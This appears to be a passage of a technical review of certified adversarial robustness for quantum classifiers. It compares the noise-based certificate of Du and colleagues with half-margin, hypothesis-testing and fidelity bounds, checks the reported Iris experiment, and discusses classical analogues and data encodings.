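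The most extreme case in the paper is the quantum kernel classifier, which tests how closely an input matches a learned pattern. It measures all n qubits and predicts class 0 only if every qubit reads 0. The other 2ⁿ − 1 results belong to class 1. Du and colleagues note that D_meas is then the full dimension D, so the bound gets weaker as the system grows. With p = 0.5 and a noisy ratio of 1.2, the certified radius falls from 0.024 for two qubits to 0.00009 for ten and 0.00000009 for twenty, although the number of classes is always two.

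Putting K = 2 into the formula for such a classifier can give a false certificate. For example, with two qubits, p = 0.5 and an input that never reads as all zeros, class 1 has a share of ¾, so its noisy score is 0.875 and that of class 0 is 0.125. The ratio is 7, and the formula with K = 2 certifies a radius of 0.82. But an attacker can replace the input with the all-zeros pattern 80% of the time, which moves it by a trace distance of 0.8, within that radius. The noisy score of class 0 then rises to 0.125 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.525, and the prediction changes. With D_meas = 4, the formula certifies a radius of 0.41, which is sound.

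### When the noise itself changes the prediction

Du and colleagues also prove that depolarising noise never changes the predicted label if the scores are exact and p is below 1. The noise multiplies every score by 1 − p and adds p/K, so the order of the scores stays the same. LaRose and Coyle had already proved this for two classes, using the fact that each label's operator covers half of the space. The proof for K classes similarly assumes that the K operators cover equal shares of the space.

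When the shares are unequal, the noise shifts the scores towards the classes that cover more of the space. Suppose a two-qubit kernel classifier gives class 0 a score of 0.6 and class 1 a score of 0.4. With p = 0.5, class 0 drops to 0.125 + 0.3 = 0.425 and class 1 rises to 0.375 + 0.2 = 0.575, so the prediction changes even though the input is the same.

The effect is stronger with more qubits, because the share of class 0 is then almost zero. For ten qubits, an input keeps label 0 only if its original score exceeds 0.56 at p = 0.1, 0.71 at p = 0.3 and 0.999 at p = 0.5. Once p is above 0.501, the noisy classifier assigns label 1 to every input.

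The same can happen with three classes on two qubits. Suppose classes A and B have one result each, class C has two, and their scores are 0.45, 0.20 and 0.35. With p = 0.5, the noisy scores are 0.35, 0.225 and 0.425, so the prediction changes from A to C.

In these cases the certificate with D_meas still holds for the noisy classifier's label. But this label may differ from the noiseless classifier's label, so the joint certification of both labels in the theorem fails.

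### Other kinds of noise

The published version of the paper includes a similar certificate for Pauli noise, which applies random flips to a qubit. Du and colleagues consider a two-class classifier that reads one qubit, with noise acting on that qubit just before the measurement. If q is the probability that the noise swaps 0 and 1, a score y becomes q + (1 − 2q)y, and the same reasoning gives

ε = ln(1 + (1 − 2q)τ/q)

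for q between 0 and ½. Setting q to p/2 turns this into the two-class formula for depolarising noise. Some Pauli noise, called dephasing, affects only the off-diagonal entries of the density matrix. It never swaps 0 and 1, so q is zero and there is no certificate.

LaRose and Coyle show that amplitude damping, in which a qubit loses energy and falls from "one" to "zero", can only raise the score of class 0. An input with label 1 keeps its label only if its original score for class 1 is above 1/(2(1 − p)), where p is now the probability of the fall. For p = 0.3, that score has to be above 0.71.

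The main theorem also assumes global noise, which replaces the state of all the qubits at once. *Barycentric and Pairwise Renyi Quantum Leakage* (2024) points out that noise in actual devices can affect each qubit separately. *Bridging Quantum Computing and Differential Privacy* argues that the global model describes noise well in deep (many-layered) circuits. This argument supports using the model as an approximation, but a certificate needs a noise model that is exact or at least conservative.

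When noise acts on each qubit separately, the layers no longer merge into one, and the circuit's structure matters again. *Quantum Differential Privacy* (2022) proves that the outputs for any two inputs quickly become indistinguishable as layers are added if 2|I|(1 − p) is below 1, where |I| measures how widely a layer spreads the influence of a qubit. If |I| is 2, for example, p must be above 0.75 in every layer.

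### The Iris experiment

Du and colleagues tested their certificate in a simulation with the Iris dataset, which contains measurements of 150 flowers from three species. They removed one species, which left 100 flowers in two classes, and used 60 for training and 40 for testing. They set the last of each flower's four measurements to zero, scaled the resulting vector to length 1, and encoded it as a state of two qubits. The classifier reads one qubit, so D_meas is 2 and the shares are equal. After 15 rounds of training, it classified all the training and test flowers correctly.

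They then chose one test flower at random. Without noise, its correct class scored 58.92%. They attacked it with a standard method that repeatedly changes the input in small steps, each in a direction that raises the loss. They tried three combinations of noise p and attack size τ:

| p | τ | Score ratio g | Ratio required | Certified? | Score before attack | Score after attack | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
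| 0.5 | 0.02 | 1.20 | 1.08 | yes | 54.46% | 52.96% | unchanged |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 1.38 | 1.85 | no | 58.04% | 57.11% | unchanged |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.20 | 1.96 | no | 54.46% | 49.42% | changed |

The required ratios are e^(2ε). Both versions of the paper also list ε as 1.04, 1.36 and 1.4, but these are values of e^ε. The correct values of ε are 0.04, 0.31 and 0.34. The mistake does not affect the comparison, because the required ratios are the squares of the printed numbers. If ε were 1.04, the required ratio would be 8.

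All three outcomes are compatible with the theorem. In the first case, the label was certified and did not change. The other two cases had no certificate, and the attack failed in the second and succeeded in the third. For this flower, the largest radius the formula can certify is 0.047 at p = 0.5 and 0.010 at p = 0.1.

However, one of the scores does not fit the stated attack size. With p = 0.5, a move of 0.02 can lower a noisy score by at most 0.01, from 54.46% to 53.46%. The reported score is 52.96%, so the attack must have moved the state by at least 0.03. The cause may be the attack's step rule, which can change each of the four input numbers by up to the permitted distance, for a total move of up to twice that distance unless the program limits it. The first two rows are also hard to reconcile. The same attack should lower the score 1.8 times as much at p = 0.1 as at p = 0.5, but the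 reported drops are 0.93 percentage points at p = 0.1 and 1.50 at p = 0.5.

### Estimating the scores from runs

The results above use exact scores. Du and colleagues also prove a version of the theorem for scores estimated from N runs. It subtracts an allowance ζ from the estimated top score and adds ζ to the estimated runner-up score before comparing their ratio with e^(2ε). Each estimate is within ζ of the true score with probability at least 1 − 2e^(−2Nζ²). With two classes, one estimate determines both scores, but with more, the user has to divide the accepted risk among the classes, which the stated probability does not account for.

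They repeated the first setting, p = 0.5 and τ = 0.02, with three numbers of runs. The required ratio is again 1.08. The paper sets ζ to 0.95, which cannot be right, since subtracting 0.95 from any of these scores gives a negative number. It probably means a confidence of 95%, and the fourth column uses the corresponding allowance:

| Runs | Estimated score before attack | Ratio without allowance | Ratio with allowance | Estimated score after attack | Label |
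|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 51.5% | 1.06 | 0.48 | 44.32% | changed |
| 500 | 52.9% | 1.12 | 0.88 | 55.80% | unchanged |
| 5,000 | 55.2% | 1.23 | 1.14 | 53.88% | unchanged |

As Du and colleagues conclude, 500 runs are too few for a certificate, but 5,000 are enough. The ratios they print leave out the allowance, and 500 runs would also seem to be enough if judged by those ratios.

The changed label at 50 runs does not show that the attack worked, because the standard error of a score estimated from 50 runs is about 7 percentage points, and the attack lowered the exact score by only 1.5 points. At 500 runs, the estimated score was higher after the attack than before it.

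Du and colleagues also give a formula for the number of runs needed to recover the noiseless label with probability β. If m is the margin without noise, they arrive at

N ≈ ln(2/(1 − β)) / (8m²(1 − p)²).

The formula's value of N is too low by a factor of 16. Each estimate has to be within half the noisy margin of the true score for the top class to be identified reliably, but the derivation allows an error of twice the noisy margin. For the flower in the experiment, with p = 0.5 and β = 0.95, the formula gives 58 runs. At a noisy score of 54.46%, a majority vote of 58 runs picks the right label only about three-quarters of the time. The corrected formula gives about 930 runs. The way N grows with the noise, as 1/(1 − p)², is correct.

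The published version adds a formula for the accuracy lost to sampling. If A is the accuracy without noise and S is the probability that the sampled label agrees with the noiseless one, the noisy accuracy is S(2A − 1) + (1 − A). For A = 0.9 and S = 0.95, this is 0.86. The formula holds for two classes if sampling errors are equally likely for correct and incorrect predictions. With more classes it overestimates the accuracy, because it counts every changed wrong label as corrected, when many change to another wrong label.

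### What the simulations can show

The proof guarantees that no attack can succeed within the certified radius, so a failed attack adds nothing to it. A successful attack would have revealed an error in the proof or the program, but the experiment was a weak check for such errors because it tested only one certified flower with exact scores, using one method of attack.

Du and colleagues also attacked the whole test set, with 300 runs per prediction and attacks of up to 0.7 in ℓ₂ distance. Without noise, accuracy fell to zero at a distance of 0.4, while the classifiers with p = 0.5 and p = 0.8 still classified some flowers correctly. At a distance of 0.5, only the classifier with p = 0.8 did. They conclude that more noise gives more robustness.

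The paper's own result about labels supports a different explanation. With equal shares and exact scores, the noise changes no label at any state, so the same attack would produce the same accuracy at every noise level. The difference must therefore come from sampling. Suppose an attack lowers the noiseless score of the correct class to 0.4. Without noise, a majority vote of 300 runs picks the correct class about once in 6,000 votes. With p = 0.8, the score is 0.48, and the vote picks the correct class by chance about 23% of the time. The same randomness lowers accuracy when the attack is weak, and at a distance of 0.1 the classifier with p = 0.8 did slightly worse than the one with p = 0.5. Random errors in the scores may also have made the attack less effective, if it relied on sampled scores.

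The published version includes a larger simulation with 10 qubits. The dataset has 400 artificial examples with 20 features each, labeled by another quantum circuit. Half were for training and half for testing, and the classifier was over 98% accurate on both. It again reads one qubit, so the certificate uses 2 rather than 1,024. Du and colleagues plot the certified radius against the noise for three of these examples, and the radius grows with p, as in the smaller simulation. They report no attacks on this dataset.

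## How tight the class-count certificate is

At p = 0.5, the class-count certificate gives the running example a radius of 0.264, while the half-margin rule gives 0.4. The half-margin rule needs neither noise nor the number of classes, and its radius is larger at every noise level. A third certificate, which Weber and colleagues derive from hypothesis testing, gives 0.447 if all the states involved are pure.

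### Proof of the half-margin rule

Let σ be the original state and ρ the attacker's, at a trace distance of τ. Both have trace 1, so the eigenvalues of ρ − σ add up to zero. The positive ones add up to τ and the negative ones to −τ. Grouping them by sign gives ρ − σ = P − N, where P and N have no negative eigenvalues and each has trace τ. The score of class k therefore changes by

y_k(ρ) − y_k(σ) = Tr(Π_k P) − Tr(Π_k N).

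The eigenvalues of Π_k lie between 0 and 1, so each term on the right is between 0 and τ, and the score changes by at most τ in either direction. If the score of A falls by τ and the next-highest score rises by τ, the margin shrinks by 2τ, so the label cannot change as long as τ is below half the margin.

The proof also works for a classifier with any kind of noise, even noise of unknown strength, because noise followed by a measurement is still a measurement. At p = 0.5, the noisy scores are 0.7 and 0.3, so the certified radius is half their margin, or 0.2.

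If the noise is depolarising and p is known, the same scores give a larger certified radius. The noise multiplies the distance between two inputs by 1 − p, so an attack of size τ separates the noisy states by only (1 − p)τ. The radius is then the noisy margin divided by 2(1 − p), which is 0.4/1 = 0.4. A user who cannot switch off the noise therefore still gets the noise-free radius, using the same value of p that the class-count certificate requires.

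### Comparing the two conditions

The class-count certificate requires the top noisy score to exceed the runner-up's by a factor of e^(2ε). To compare this with the half-margin rule, write it in terms of the scores without noise, y_A and y_B. Let

s = K(1 − p)/p.

This number is large when there are many classes or little noise. If the classes cover equal shares of the space, the noisy score of class k is p/K + (1 − p)y_k, which equals (p/K)(1 + s·y_k). The privacy factor e^ε is 1 + sτ. The common factor p/K cancels, and the condition becomes

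1 + s·y_A > (1 + sτ)²(1 + s·y_B).

Subtracting 1 + s·y_B from both sides and dividing by s gives

y_A − y_B > (2τ + sτ²)(1 + s·y_B).

The half-margin rule requires only y_A − y_B > 2τ. The right-hand side of the class-count condition is larger than 2τ whenever p is below 1, because s is then positive. The half-margin rule therefore covers every attack size that the class-count certificate covers, and some that the certificate does not. For a fixed number of classes, the two conditions agree only in the limit as p approaches 1 and s approaches 0.

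For scores of 0.9 and 0.1, with any further classes at zero, the half-margin radius is 0.4 in every row of this table:

| Classes K | Noise p | s | Class-count radius | Share of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 | 18 | 0.082 | 21% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.264 | 66% |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.22 | 0.376 | 94% |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.398 | 99% |
| 10 | 0.5 | 10 | 0.124 | 31% |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 1,000 | 0.0020 | 0.5% |

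The number of classes affects the certificate only through s, so more noise can compensate for more classes. In this example, reaching half the noise-free radius takes s = 4.14, which corresponds to p = 0.33 for two classes, 0.71 for ten and 0.996 for a thousand. Even at full confidence, with scores of 1 and 0, the class-count radius for a thousand classes and p = 0.5 is 0.031, compared with 0.5 from the half-margin rule.

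### Where the certificate loses its radius

The certificate is loose because it uses ratios to bound additive changes. At a trace distance of 0.264, with two classes and p = 0.5, a noisy score can change by at most half the distance, or 0.132. If A starts at 0.7 and B at 0.3, A therefore keeps at least 0.568 and B reaches at most 0.432. The privacy bound allows every noisy score to change by a factor of 1.53, so it cannot rule out a tie at 0.458.

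The factor is too large for most scores because it divides the largest change by the smallest possible noisy score, here 0.25. It is accurate for a class with that score, but for a class with a score of 0.7, a change of 0.132 is a much smaller proportion. The minimum score is p/K, so adding classes lowers it and makes the overestimate worse.

Du and colleagues also give a simpler formula for two classes, which loses more. If h is the ratio of the scores without noise and p is at least one half, it certifies

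τ < (h − 1) / (4(h + 1) + 8(1 − p)/p).

For h = 9 and p = 0.5, this gives 0.167 instead of 0.264. The simplification replaces a squared term with a larger linear one, so the radius approaches only a quarter of the margin, or 0.2, as p approaches 1.

### More noise improves the bound, not the classifier

For two classes, the certified radius in the table rises from 0.082 to 0.398 as p increases. The classifier's true radius stays the same, because depolarising noise with equal shares does not change any exact prediction.

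The one-qubit classifier from the running example has a true radius of exactly 0.4 at every noise level below 1. The class-count certificate certifies about a fifth of that radius at p = 0.1 and nearly all of it at p = 0.99, but the half-margin rule gives the whole radius without any noise. Adding noise to use the class-count certificate therefore has no benefit if the scores are exact, and is a disadvantage if they are estimated.

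### What the noise costs in runs

Suppose there are two classes and a user estimates the noisy score of A from N runs. As before, the allowance for sampling error is δ = √(ln(1/α)/2N), where α is the accepted risk.

The noise multiplies the margin m by 1 − p but does not reduce δ. After subtracting the allowance, the guaranteed noisy margin is (1 − p)m − 2δ. Dividing by 2(1 − p) turns it into a radius for the input:

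R = m/2 − δ/(1 − p).

Sampling error therefore reduces the half-margin radius by δ/(1 − p). To keep the reduction below a chosen amount e, the user needs

N = ln(1/α) / (2e²(1 − p)²).

For a reduction of 0.02 and a risk of 0.1%, the number of runs is about 8,600 without noise, 35,000 at p = 0.5, 860,000 at p = 0.9 and 86 million at p = 0.99.

Finding the right label without certifying a radius takes only 2·ln(1/α)/((1 − p)²m²) runs. The example needs 22 runs without noise and about 216,000 at p = 0.99. The formula in the main text of the preprint by Du and colleagues has the correct factor, 1 − p. The appendix instead gives the noisy margin as p times the original one, apparently from a draft in which p was the probability that the state survives.

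Sampling changes which noise level is best for the class-count certificate. With 10,000 runs and a risk of 0.1%, the radii in the two-class example are:

| Noise p | Class-count certificate | Half-margin rule with known p |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0.381 |
| 0.1 | 0.072 | 0.379 |
| 0.5 | 0.231 | 0.363 |
| 0.75 | 0.268 | 0.326 |
| 0.9 | 0.197 | 0.214 |
| 0.99 | none | none |

The class-count radius peaks near p = 0.75 and then falls, because the sampling error grows faster than the bound improves. At p = 0.99 the noisy scores are 0.504 and 0.496, and 10,000 runs are too few to tell which class is ahead. Even at its peak, the radius is well below the 0.381 that the same number of runs gives without noise.

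With a thousand classes, the noise level of 0.996 needed for half the noise-free radius would multiply the number of runs by about 59,000.

### Classification as a hypothesis test

The half-margin rule assumes that A can lose a full τ from any starting score. Weber and colleagues use the actual scores at the input to find how much A can lose from there.

Suppose someone receives one copy of a state that is either σ or ρ and has to decide which. Answering ρ when the state is σ is a false alarm, and answering σ when the state is ρ is a miss. Let β(α) be the lowest miss probability of any test whose false-alarm probability is at most α.

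We can use a classifier as such a test by guessing σ when the label is A and ρ otherwise. In the running example, the test's false-alarm probability is 0.1, because A's score at σ is 0.9. Its miss probability is A's score at ρ. This score is at least β(0.1), the lowest miss probability possible for a test with that false-alarm probability. If β(0.1) is above one half, the label at ρ is still A.

With more than two classes, the certificate also has to limit how far a rival can rise. For each rival k, consider a test that answers ρ only when the label is k. Its false-alarm probability is k's score at σ, which is at most y_B. Its miss probability is 1 minus k's score at ρ, so k's score at ρ is at most 1 − β(y_B). The label is therefore safe if

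β(1 − y_A) + β(y_B) > 1.

A quantum version of the Neyman–Pearson lemma gives the best test: measure in the eigenbasis of ρ − tσ and choose ρ when the outcome has a positive eigenvalue. A larger t makes the test choose ρ less often, so one adjusts t until the false-alarm probability reaches the permitted level. If some eigenvalues are zero, reaching that level exactly may require choosing at random for those outcomes.

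For two classes, the condition is tight. Suppose β(0.1) is at most one half for some state ρ. We can then use the best test to build a classifier that outputs A when the test result is σ and B when it is ρ. This classifier gives A and B scores of 0.9 and 0.1 at σ, but A's score at ρ is at most one half, so A no longer has the higher score. The same argument applies to more classes if the scores of A and B at σ sum to 1.

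### The radius for pure states

For pure states, the certificate has a simple geometric form. A pure state can be written as a vector of length 1. If two such vectors are at an angle θ, the states have fidelity cos²θ and trace distance sin θ. The score of A is cos² of the angle between the state's vector and the subspace that belongs to class A. (Adding helper qubits brings every measurement into this form without changing the angles between inputs.)

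A score of 0.9 corresponds to an angle of 18.4°. Turning the vector by θ can increase this angle by at most θ, and A's score reaches one half at 45°. The attacker therefore has to turn the vector by at least 26.6°, which corresponds to a trace distance of sin 26.6°, or 0.447, and a fidelity of 0.8.

For any two scores that add up to 1, the radius is

R = (√y_A − √y_B)/√2.

The half-margin rule certifies a smaller trace distance because it allows for a drop that is impossible from a score of 0.9. At a trace distance of 0.447, some measurement lowers a score by 0.447, from 0.724 to 0.276, but a classifier that starts at 0.9 can lose only 0.4. The difference between the two rules is larger for more confident predictions. Scores of 0.55 and 0.45 give about 0.050 under both rules, while scores of 0.99 and 0.01 give 0.490 under the half-margin rule and 0.633 under the rule for pure states.

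### All three certificates under depolarising noise

Weber and colleagues compare the three certificates for a single qubit with two classes, where the original state and the attacker's are pure before the noise acts. They work out the best test between the two noisy states and solve for the largest safe trace distance. Their comparison uses the noisy top score as its starting point. If that score is 0.7, the formulas give:

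| Noise p | Top score without noise, if shares are equal | Class-count | Half-margin with known p | Hypothesis testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.72 | 0.029 | 0.222 | 0.228 |
| 0.3 | 0.79 | 0.113 | 0.286 | 0.299 |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.264 | 0.400 | 0.447 |

The hypothesis-testing radius is the largest at each noise level, which matches the paper's plots. All three radii grow with the noise, and the paper concludes that depolarising noise can improve the certificate. But the rows describe different classifiers, because one that still reaches 0.7 after stronger noise must have been more confident without it.

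If the classifier stays the same and only the noise changes, their formula gives no gain from more noise. For noise-free scores of 0.9 and 0.1, the hypothesis-testing radius is 0.447 at every noise level up to p = 0.5, then falls to 0.415 at p = 0.9 and 0.402 at p = 0.99. As p approaches 1, the hypothesis-testing radius approaches the half-margin radius of 0.4 from above, while the class-count radius approaches it from below.

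The fall occurs because the certificate uses only the noisy scores. At p = 0.9 these are 0.54 and 0.46, which could also come from a classifier whose class A covers more than half of the space. Such a classifier can change its label at a smaller distance. A user who knows that the classes cover equal shares of the space can calculate the noise-free scores from the noisy ones and use the pure-state formula, which gives 0.447 again.

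### Attackers who use mixed states

The pure-state radius does not guarantee robustness against an attacker who can prepare mixed states. In the running one-qubit classifier, the mixed state that produces a tie is 0.4 away from the original, which is inside the pure-state radius of 0.447.

For a pure original state and a mixed attack, Weber and colleagues give the separate condition

τ < δ(1 − √(1 − δ²)),

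where δ is the pure-state radius. Their argument is that any mixture of certified pure states is also safe, and the formula is a lower bound on how far such mixtures extend in every direction. It certifies only 0.047 in the running example. (Their printed definition of δ leaves out a square root that their pure-state formula contains, and with that definition the result is 0.099.) In their own plots, the half-margin rule always gives more than this condition.

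The fidelity theorem certifies every state whose fidelity with the original state is above 0.8. It also covers mixed states and gives a better result than the separate condition. When the original state is pure, a state at trace distance τ from it has fidelity at least 1 − τ, so the theorem certifies every state at a trace distance below 0.2.

They leave open how much of the loss for mixed states is avoidable. For certificates that state a single trace distance, the tie at 0.4 shows that no rule based only on these two scores can certify a larger distance than the half-margin rule. For every pair of scores that add up to 1, there is a one-qubit classifier with a tie at half the margin.

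The fidelity theorem and the half-margin rule each certify some states that the other misses, so a user can treat a state as safe if either one certifies it. A pure state at a trace distance of 0.43 has a fidelity of 0.815, and only the fidelity theorem certifies it. The mixed state (0.7, 0; 0, 0.3) is at a trace distance of 0.3 from "zero" and has a fidelity of 0.7, and only the half-margin rule certifies it. The general test condition covers both states because it depends on the particular state rather than on a single distance. For the mixed state, β(0.1) is 0.63.

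Guan, Fang and Ying (2020) argue in *Robustness Verification of Quantum Classifiers* that fidelity is the better measure for quantum classifiers. Trace distance describes how well two states can be told apart from a single copy, while fidelity is relevant when many copies are available. A classifier uses many copies because it estimates its scores from repeated runs. But the right measure also depends on what limits the attacker. If an attacker can replace the input 30% of the time, the trace distance is at most 0.3 whatever the replacement is, and the half-margin rule applies directly. Replacing "zero" with "one" at that rate produces the mixed state above, which the fidelity theorem does not certify.

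### When the top two scores do not add up to one

With three or more classes, the top two scores usually add up to less than 1. Weber and colleagues leave open whether their condition is tight in this case. It is not, because a formula by Guan and colleagues certifies more from the same two scores. For any number of classes, the label is safe if

1 − F < ½(√y_A − √y_B)².

Suppose class A has a score of 0.6 and four other classes have 0.1 each. For pure states, Weber and colleagues' condition certifies a trace distance of 0.278, and Guan and colleagues' formula certifies 0.324.

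| Scores of A and B | Half-margin rule | Weber and colleagues, pure states | Guan and colleagues, pure states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.400 | 0.447 | 0.447 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.200 | 0.204 | 0.204 |
| 0.6 and 0.1 | 0.250 | 0.278 | 0.324 |
| 0.4 and 0.1 | 0.150 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

The hypothesis-testing condition certifies less than the full radius because it bounds A's fall and B's rise separately. At a trace distance of 0.278, A's score could fall from 0.6 to 0.32 under one classifier, and B's could rise from 0.1 to 0.32 under another, but no single classifier can produce both changes. Turning the vector directly away from A also raises the scores of the other three classes, so B gains only part of what A loses. With two classes, B gains everything A loses, and the same test is the worst case for both.

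A short calculation shows that the formula of Guan and colleagues cannot be improved. The original state's vector has a part in A's subspace, a part in B's and a remainder, with lengths √0.6, √0.1 and √0.3. Replacing the first two lengths with their average, 0.545, keeping the remainder and rescaling the result to length 1 gives the nearest vector with a tie between A and B. The squared length before rescaling is 2 × 0.545² + 0.3, or 0.895, which is also the fidelity between the new state and the original. The trace distance between them is therefore √(1 − 0.895), or 0.324. In the new state, A and B have probability 0.332 each and the other three classes have 0.112 each.

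If the classifier measures the input directly, without helper qubits, this tied state is a possible input. Some classifier with these scores therefore fails just beyond the certified distance, so the bound is tight in fidelity for every number of classes. No fidelity threshold based only on the top two scores can be better, although a condition for each state, like the one with β, could still cover more states.

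The half-margin rule is also tight with more than two classes if the original state can be mixed. Take a three-level system whose density matrix has 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and let each level be a class. Moving 0.15 from the first entry to the third produces a tie at a trace distance of 0.15, which is half the 0.3 margin between the top two classes.

The sampling procedure of Weber and colleagues estimates only the top score, so its certificate does not improve when the runner-up score is low. Even with exact scores, a top score of 0.6 alone certifies a radius of only 0.101 for pure states, instead of the 0.324 certified when the low runner-up score is also used.

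### Using a score bound before an exact calculation

If the whole classifier is available, the exact method based on convex optimisation can find the true radius, but it takes much more computation than the score bounds. Guan and colleagues therefore choose a distance to check, apply their score formula to every input in the dataset, and run the exact method only on the inputs that the formula does not certify. For each of these, the exact method either proves that the input is safe or returns an adversarial example, which they can add to the training data.

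According to Guan and Ying, the formula usually leaves only a small fraction of the inputs for the exact method. The formula is therefore tight enough for the distances they tested, but it may still be far from the true radius, because even a loose bound certifies most inputs when the chosen distance is small.

The exact method is efficient only because it allows mixed states. The average of two mixed states is also a mixed state, so the set of possible attacks is convex. Pure states don't form a convex set, because averaging two different ones gives a mixed state. Guan and colleagues show that restricting the attacker to pure states turns the calculation into a type of problem that is NP-hard in general. The score formula requires the same simple calculation whether or not the attacker is restricted to pure states.

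## Whether independence from the model is a quantum advantage

Du and colleagues see their certificate as a reason to run a classifier on a quantum computer even if it is no faster there. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Classical classifiers get differential privacy from added Laplace noise, and the resulting radius contains Δf, the sensitivity of the layers before the noise.
2. Depolarising noise gives a quantum classifier a radius that contains neither the circuit nor the position of the noise.
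3. No known classical noise has this property and also gives differential privacy.
4. Quantum classifiers therefore have a security advantage, for classical data as well as for quantum data.

Du and colleagues are more cautious in the published version, where they write that they "cannot rigorously prove this quantum advantage" over classical methods in general and can show it only for their example, the kernel perceptron. The survey *Quantum Adversarial Machine Learning* calls the advantages of quantum machine learning as a whole "highly context-dependent". The idea of using depolarising noise has still spread beyond classifiers. *Answering Counting Queries with Differential Privacy on a Quantum Computer* (2026) cites it as the motivation for using the same noise to count database records privately.

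### Classical noise without a model constant

The certificate no longer depends on the sensitivity Δf if the Laplace noise is added to the image itself. Lecuyer and colleagues, whose method Du and colleagues use for the comparison, list this as their first option and call its sensitivity analysis trivial. If distance is the sum of the absolute changes, noise of scale 1 and noisy scores of 0.9 and 0.1 give a certified radius of 1.10 for every network. For ℓ₂ distance, this radius has to be divided by the square root of the number of input values, which gives 0.55 for the four measurements of an iris flower and 0.003 for a photograph with 150,528 values. This severe loss depends on the size of the input and is the same for every model.

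Du and colleagues leave out Gaussian noise because its privacy guarantee has an added δ, while theirs has none. That makes sense when comparing privacy guarantees, but the claimed advantage is about robustness, and the radius from Gaussian smoothing contains no δ and no constant that depends on the model.

Noise whose position does not matter also has a classical counterpart. A reversible classical circuit on n bits permutes the 2ⁿ bit strings. Suppose that at some step, with probability p, a uniformly random string replaces the current one. The remaining gates turn it into another uniformly random string, so the result is the same wherever the replacement happens. If the classifier reads its label from one bit, each class has a noisy score of at least p/2, and the privacy bound is the same as for a two-class quantum neural network. Mathematically, this is depolarising noise on diagonal density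 matrices.

### Random labels

A simpler construction works for any classical classifier, reversible or not. With probability p, ignore the input and output one of the K labels at random, all with equal probability. Otherwise, run the classifier as usual. A score y becomes

p/K + (1 − p)y,

which is the formula for depolarising noise with equal shares. The rest of the derivation also carries over, so the certified radius is again p(√g − 1) / (K(1 − p)), where g is the ratio of the top two noisy scores. The radius is now a total variation distance between distributions of inputs. The shares are exactly 1/K for any number of classes, whereas a quantum measurement of whole qubits has trouble with three or ten.

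The method is a form of randomized response, an old technique for asking people sensitive questions. *Entanglement-Assisted Quantum Differential Privacy* (2026) describes it as the most basic private mechanism, in which a person reports the true answer only with a certain probability. Depolarising noise similarly leaves a quantum state unchanged only with a certain probability.

Du and colleagues suggest drop-out, which switches off random parts of a network, as a possible classical analogue, but doubt that it gives differential privacy. Even switching off the whole input with probability p would not be enough, because a network given a blank image always outputs the same label, so the other labels get no minimum score. Choosing the label at random whenever the input is switched off would give every label a minimum score.

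### Exact inputs and noisy inputs

The random-label certificate is valid but useless for ordinary files. A classifier reads the same image file every time, so one look is enough to tell two different files apart. Their total variation distance is therefore 1, even if they differ in a single pixel. The certified radius is always below ½, so the certificate covers no other file. With two classes, p = 0.5 and original scores of 1 and 0, the radius is 0.37, and the certificate protects only against an attacker who swaps the file in fewer than 37% of the runs.

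The privacy guarantee is still meaningful at distance 1. *Entanglement-Assisted Quantum Differential Privacy* explains that randomized response has to protect every pair of possible answers, however different. In the example, switching files changes a label's probability by a factor of at most 3. But the robustness lemma requires a lead of 3², or 9, and the largest possible lead is 0.75/0.25, or 3.

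The certificate becomes useful if the input is noisy. Suppose each reading of an image carries Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5, and the scores before random labelling are 0.9 and 0.1. With p = 0.5, the certified total variation distance is 0.264, which corresponds to an ℓ₂ distance of 0.34. Without the random labels, the certified ℓ₂ distance is 0.52 by the half-margin rule and 0.64 by the Neyman–Pearson bound. The random labels only weaken the certificate, so all the protection comes from the input noise, which limits how well anyone can distinguish two nearby images using one noisy copy.

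Quantum classifiers have such a limit without added noise, because different quantum states can overlap so much that no measurement reliably distinguishes them. For classical data, the overlap depends on how the designer encodes the data.

### What the encoding contributes

The simplest encoding writes the data as a string of bits and prepares each qubit as "zero" or "one". Different strings then give perfectly distinguishable states, with a trace distance of 1, so the quantum certificate, like the classical one, guarantees no robustness.

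Rotation encoding uses one qubit for each number x in the data and rotates the qubit's state by an angle proportional to x. If the state is (cos(cx/2), sin(cx/2)), changing x by δ moves it by a trace distance of |sin(cδ/2)|, for changes up to π/c. The designer chooses the scale c. For scores of 0.9 and 0.1, the half-margin rule certifies a trace distance of 0.4, which allows x to change by 0.82 if c is 1 but only by 0.082 if c is 10. Someone who sees only the scores cannot tell which limit on x applies, just as they cannot tell Δf in the classical case.

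Some circuits feed the data in several times, with trained gates in between. Each repetition can increase the angle between two states, so ten repetitions with c = 1 can also reduce the guaranteed change to 0.082. If training adjusts c as well, the radius for the data depends on trained weights.

*Differential Privacy Amplification in Quantum and Quantum-inspired Algorithms* (2022) proves that an encoding can provide privacy by itself. If the overlap between encoded datasets, measured by a number κ̂, is above zero, every quantum algorithm that receives only the encoded data has some differential privacy. As *Bridging Quantum Computing and Differential Privacy* restates the result, no outcome's probability can change by more than √(1 − κ̂), the trace distance between two pure states with fidelity κ̂. For rotation encoding, κ̂ is zero and the guarantee disappears. This agrees with the formula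 above, because a large enough change in one number turns its qubit into a perfectly distinguishable state. A robustness certificate can still cover small changes.

Adding noise to the data before encoding does not obviously favour quantum computers either. According to *Bridging Quantum Computing and Differential Privacy*, Yoshida and Hayashi showed that this reduces a quantum algorithm's performance more than classical differential privacy does, and brings less advantage.

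### From trace distance to distance between data

Du and colleagues use amplitude encoding, which turns a list of numbers into the vector of a quantum state. The list has to have length 1. For two such lists x and x′ at an ℓ₂ distance of l, the product x · x′ is 1 − l²/2, and the trace distance is

τ = √(1 − (x · x′)²) = l·√(1 − l²/4).

The trace distance is never more than the ℓ₂ distance, so a certified trace distance is also a certified ℓ₂ distance. For example, (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) have a trace distance of 0.28 and an ℓ₂ distance of 0.283.

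Both versions of the paper print l·√(1 − l²/2), which would give 0.277. The preprint adds that this is at least l, but the printed formula is smaller than l. Replacing the trace distance in the theorem with an ℓ₂ distance is sound because τ is at most l. If τ were larger than l, the replacement could certify perturbations that the theorem does not cover.

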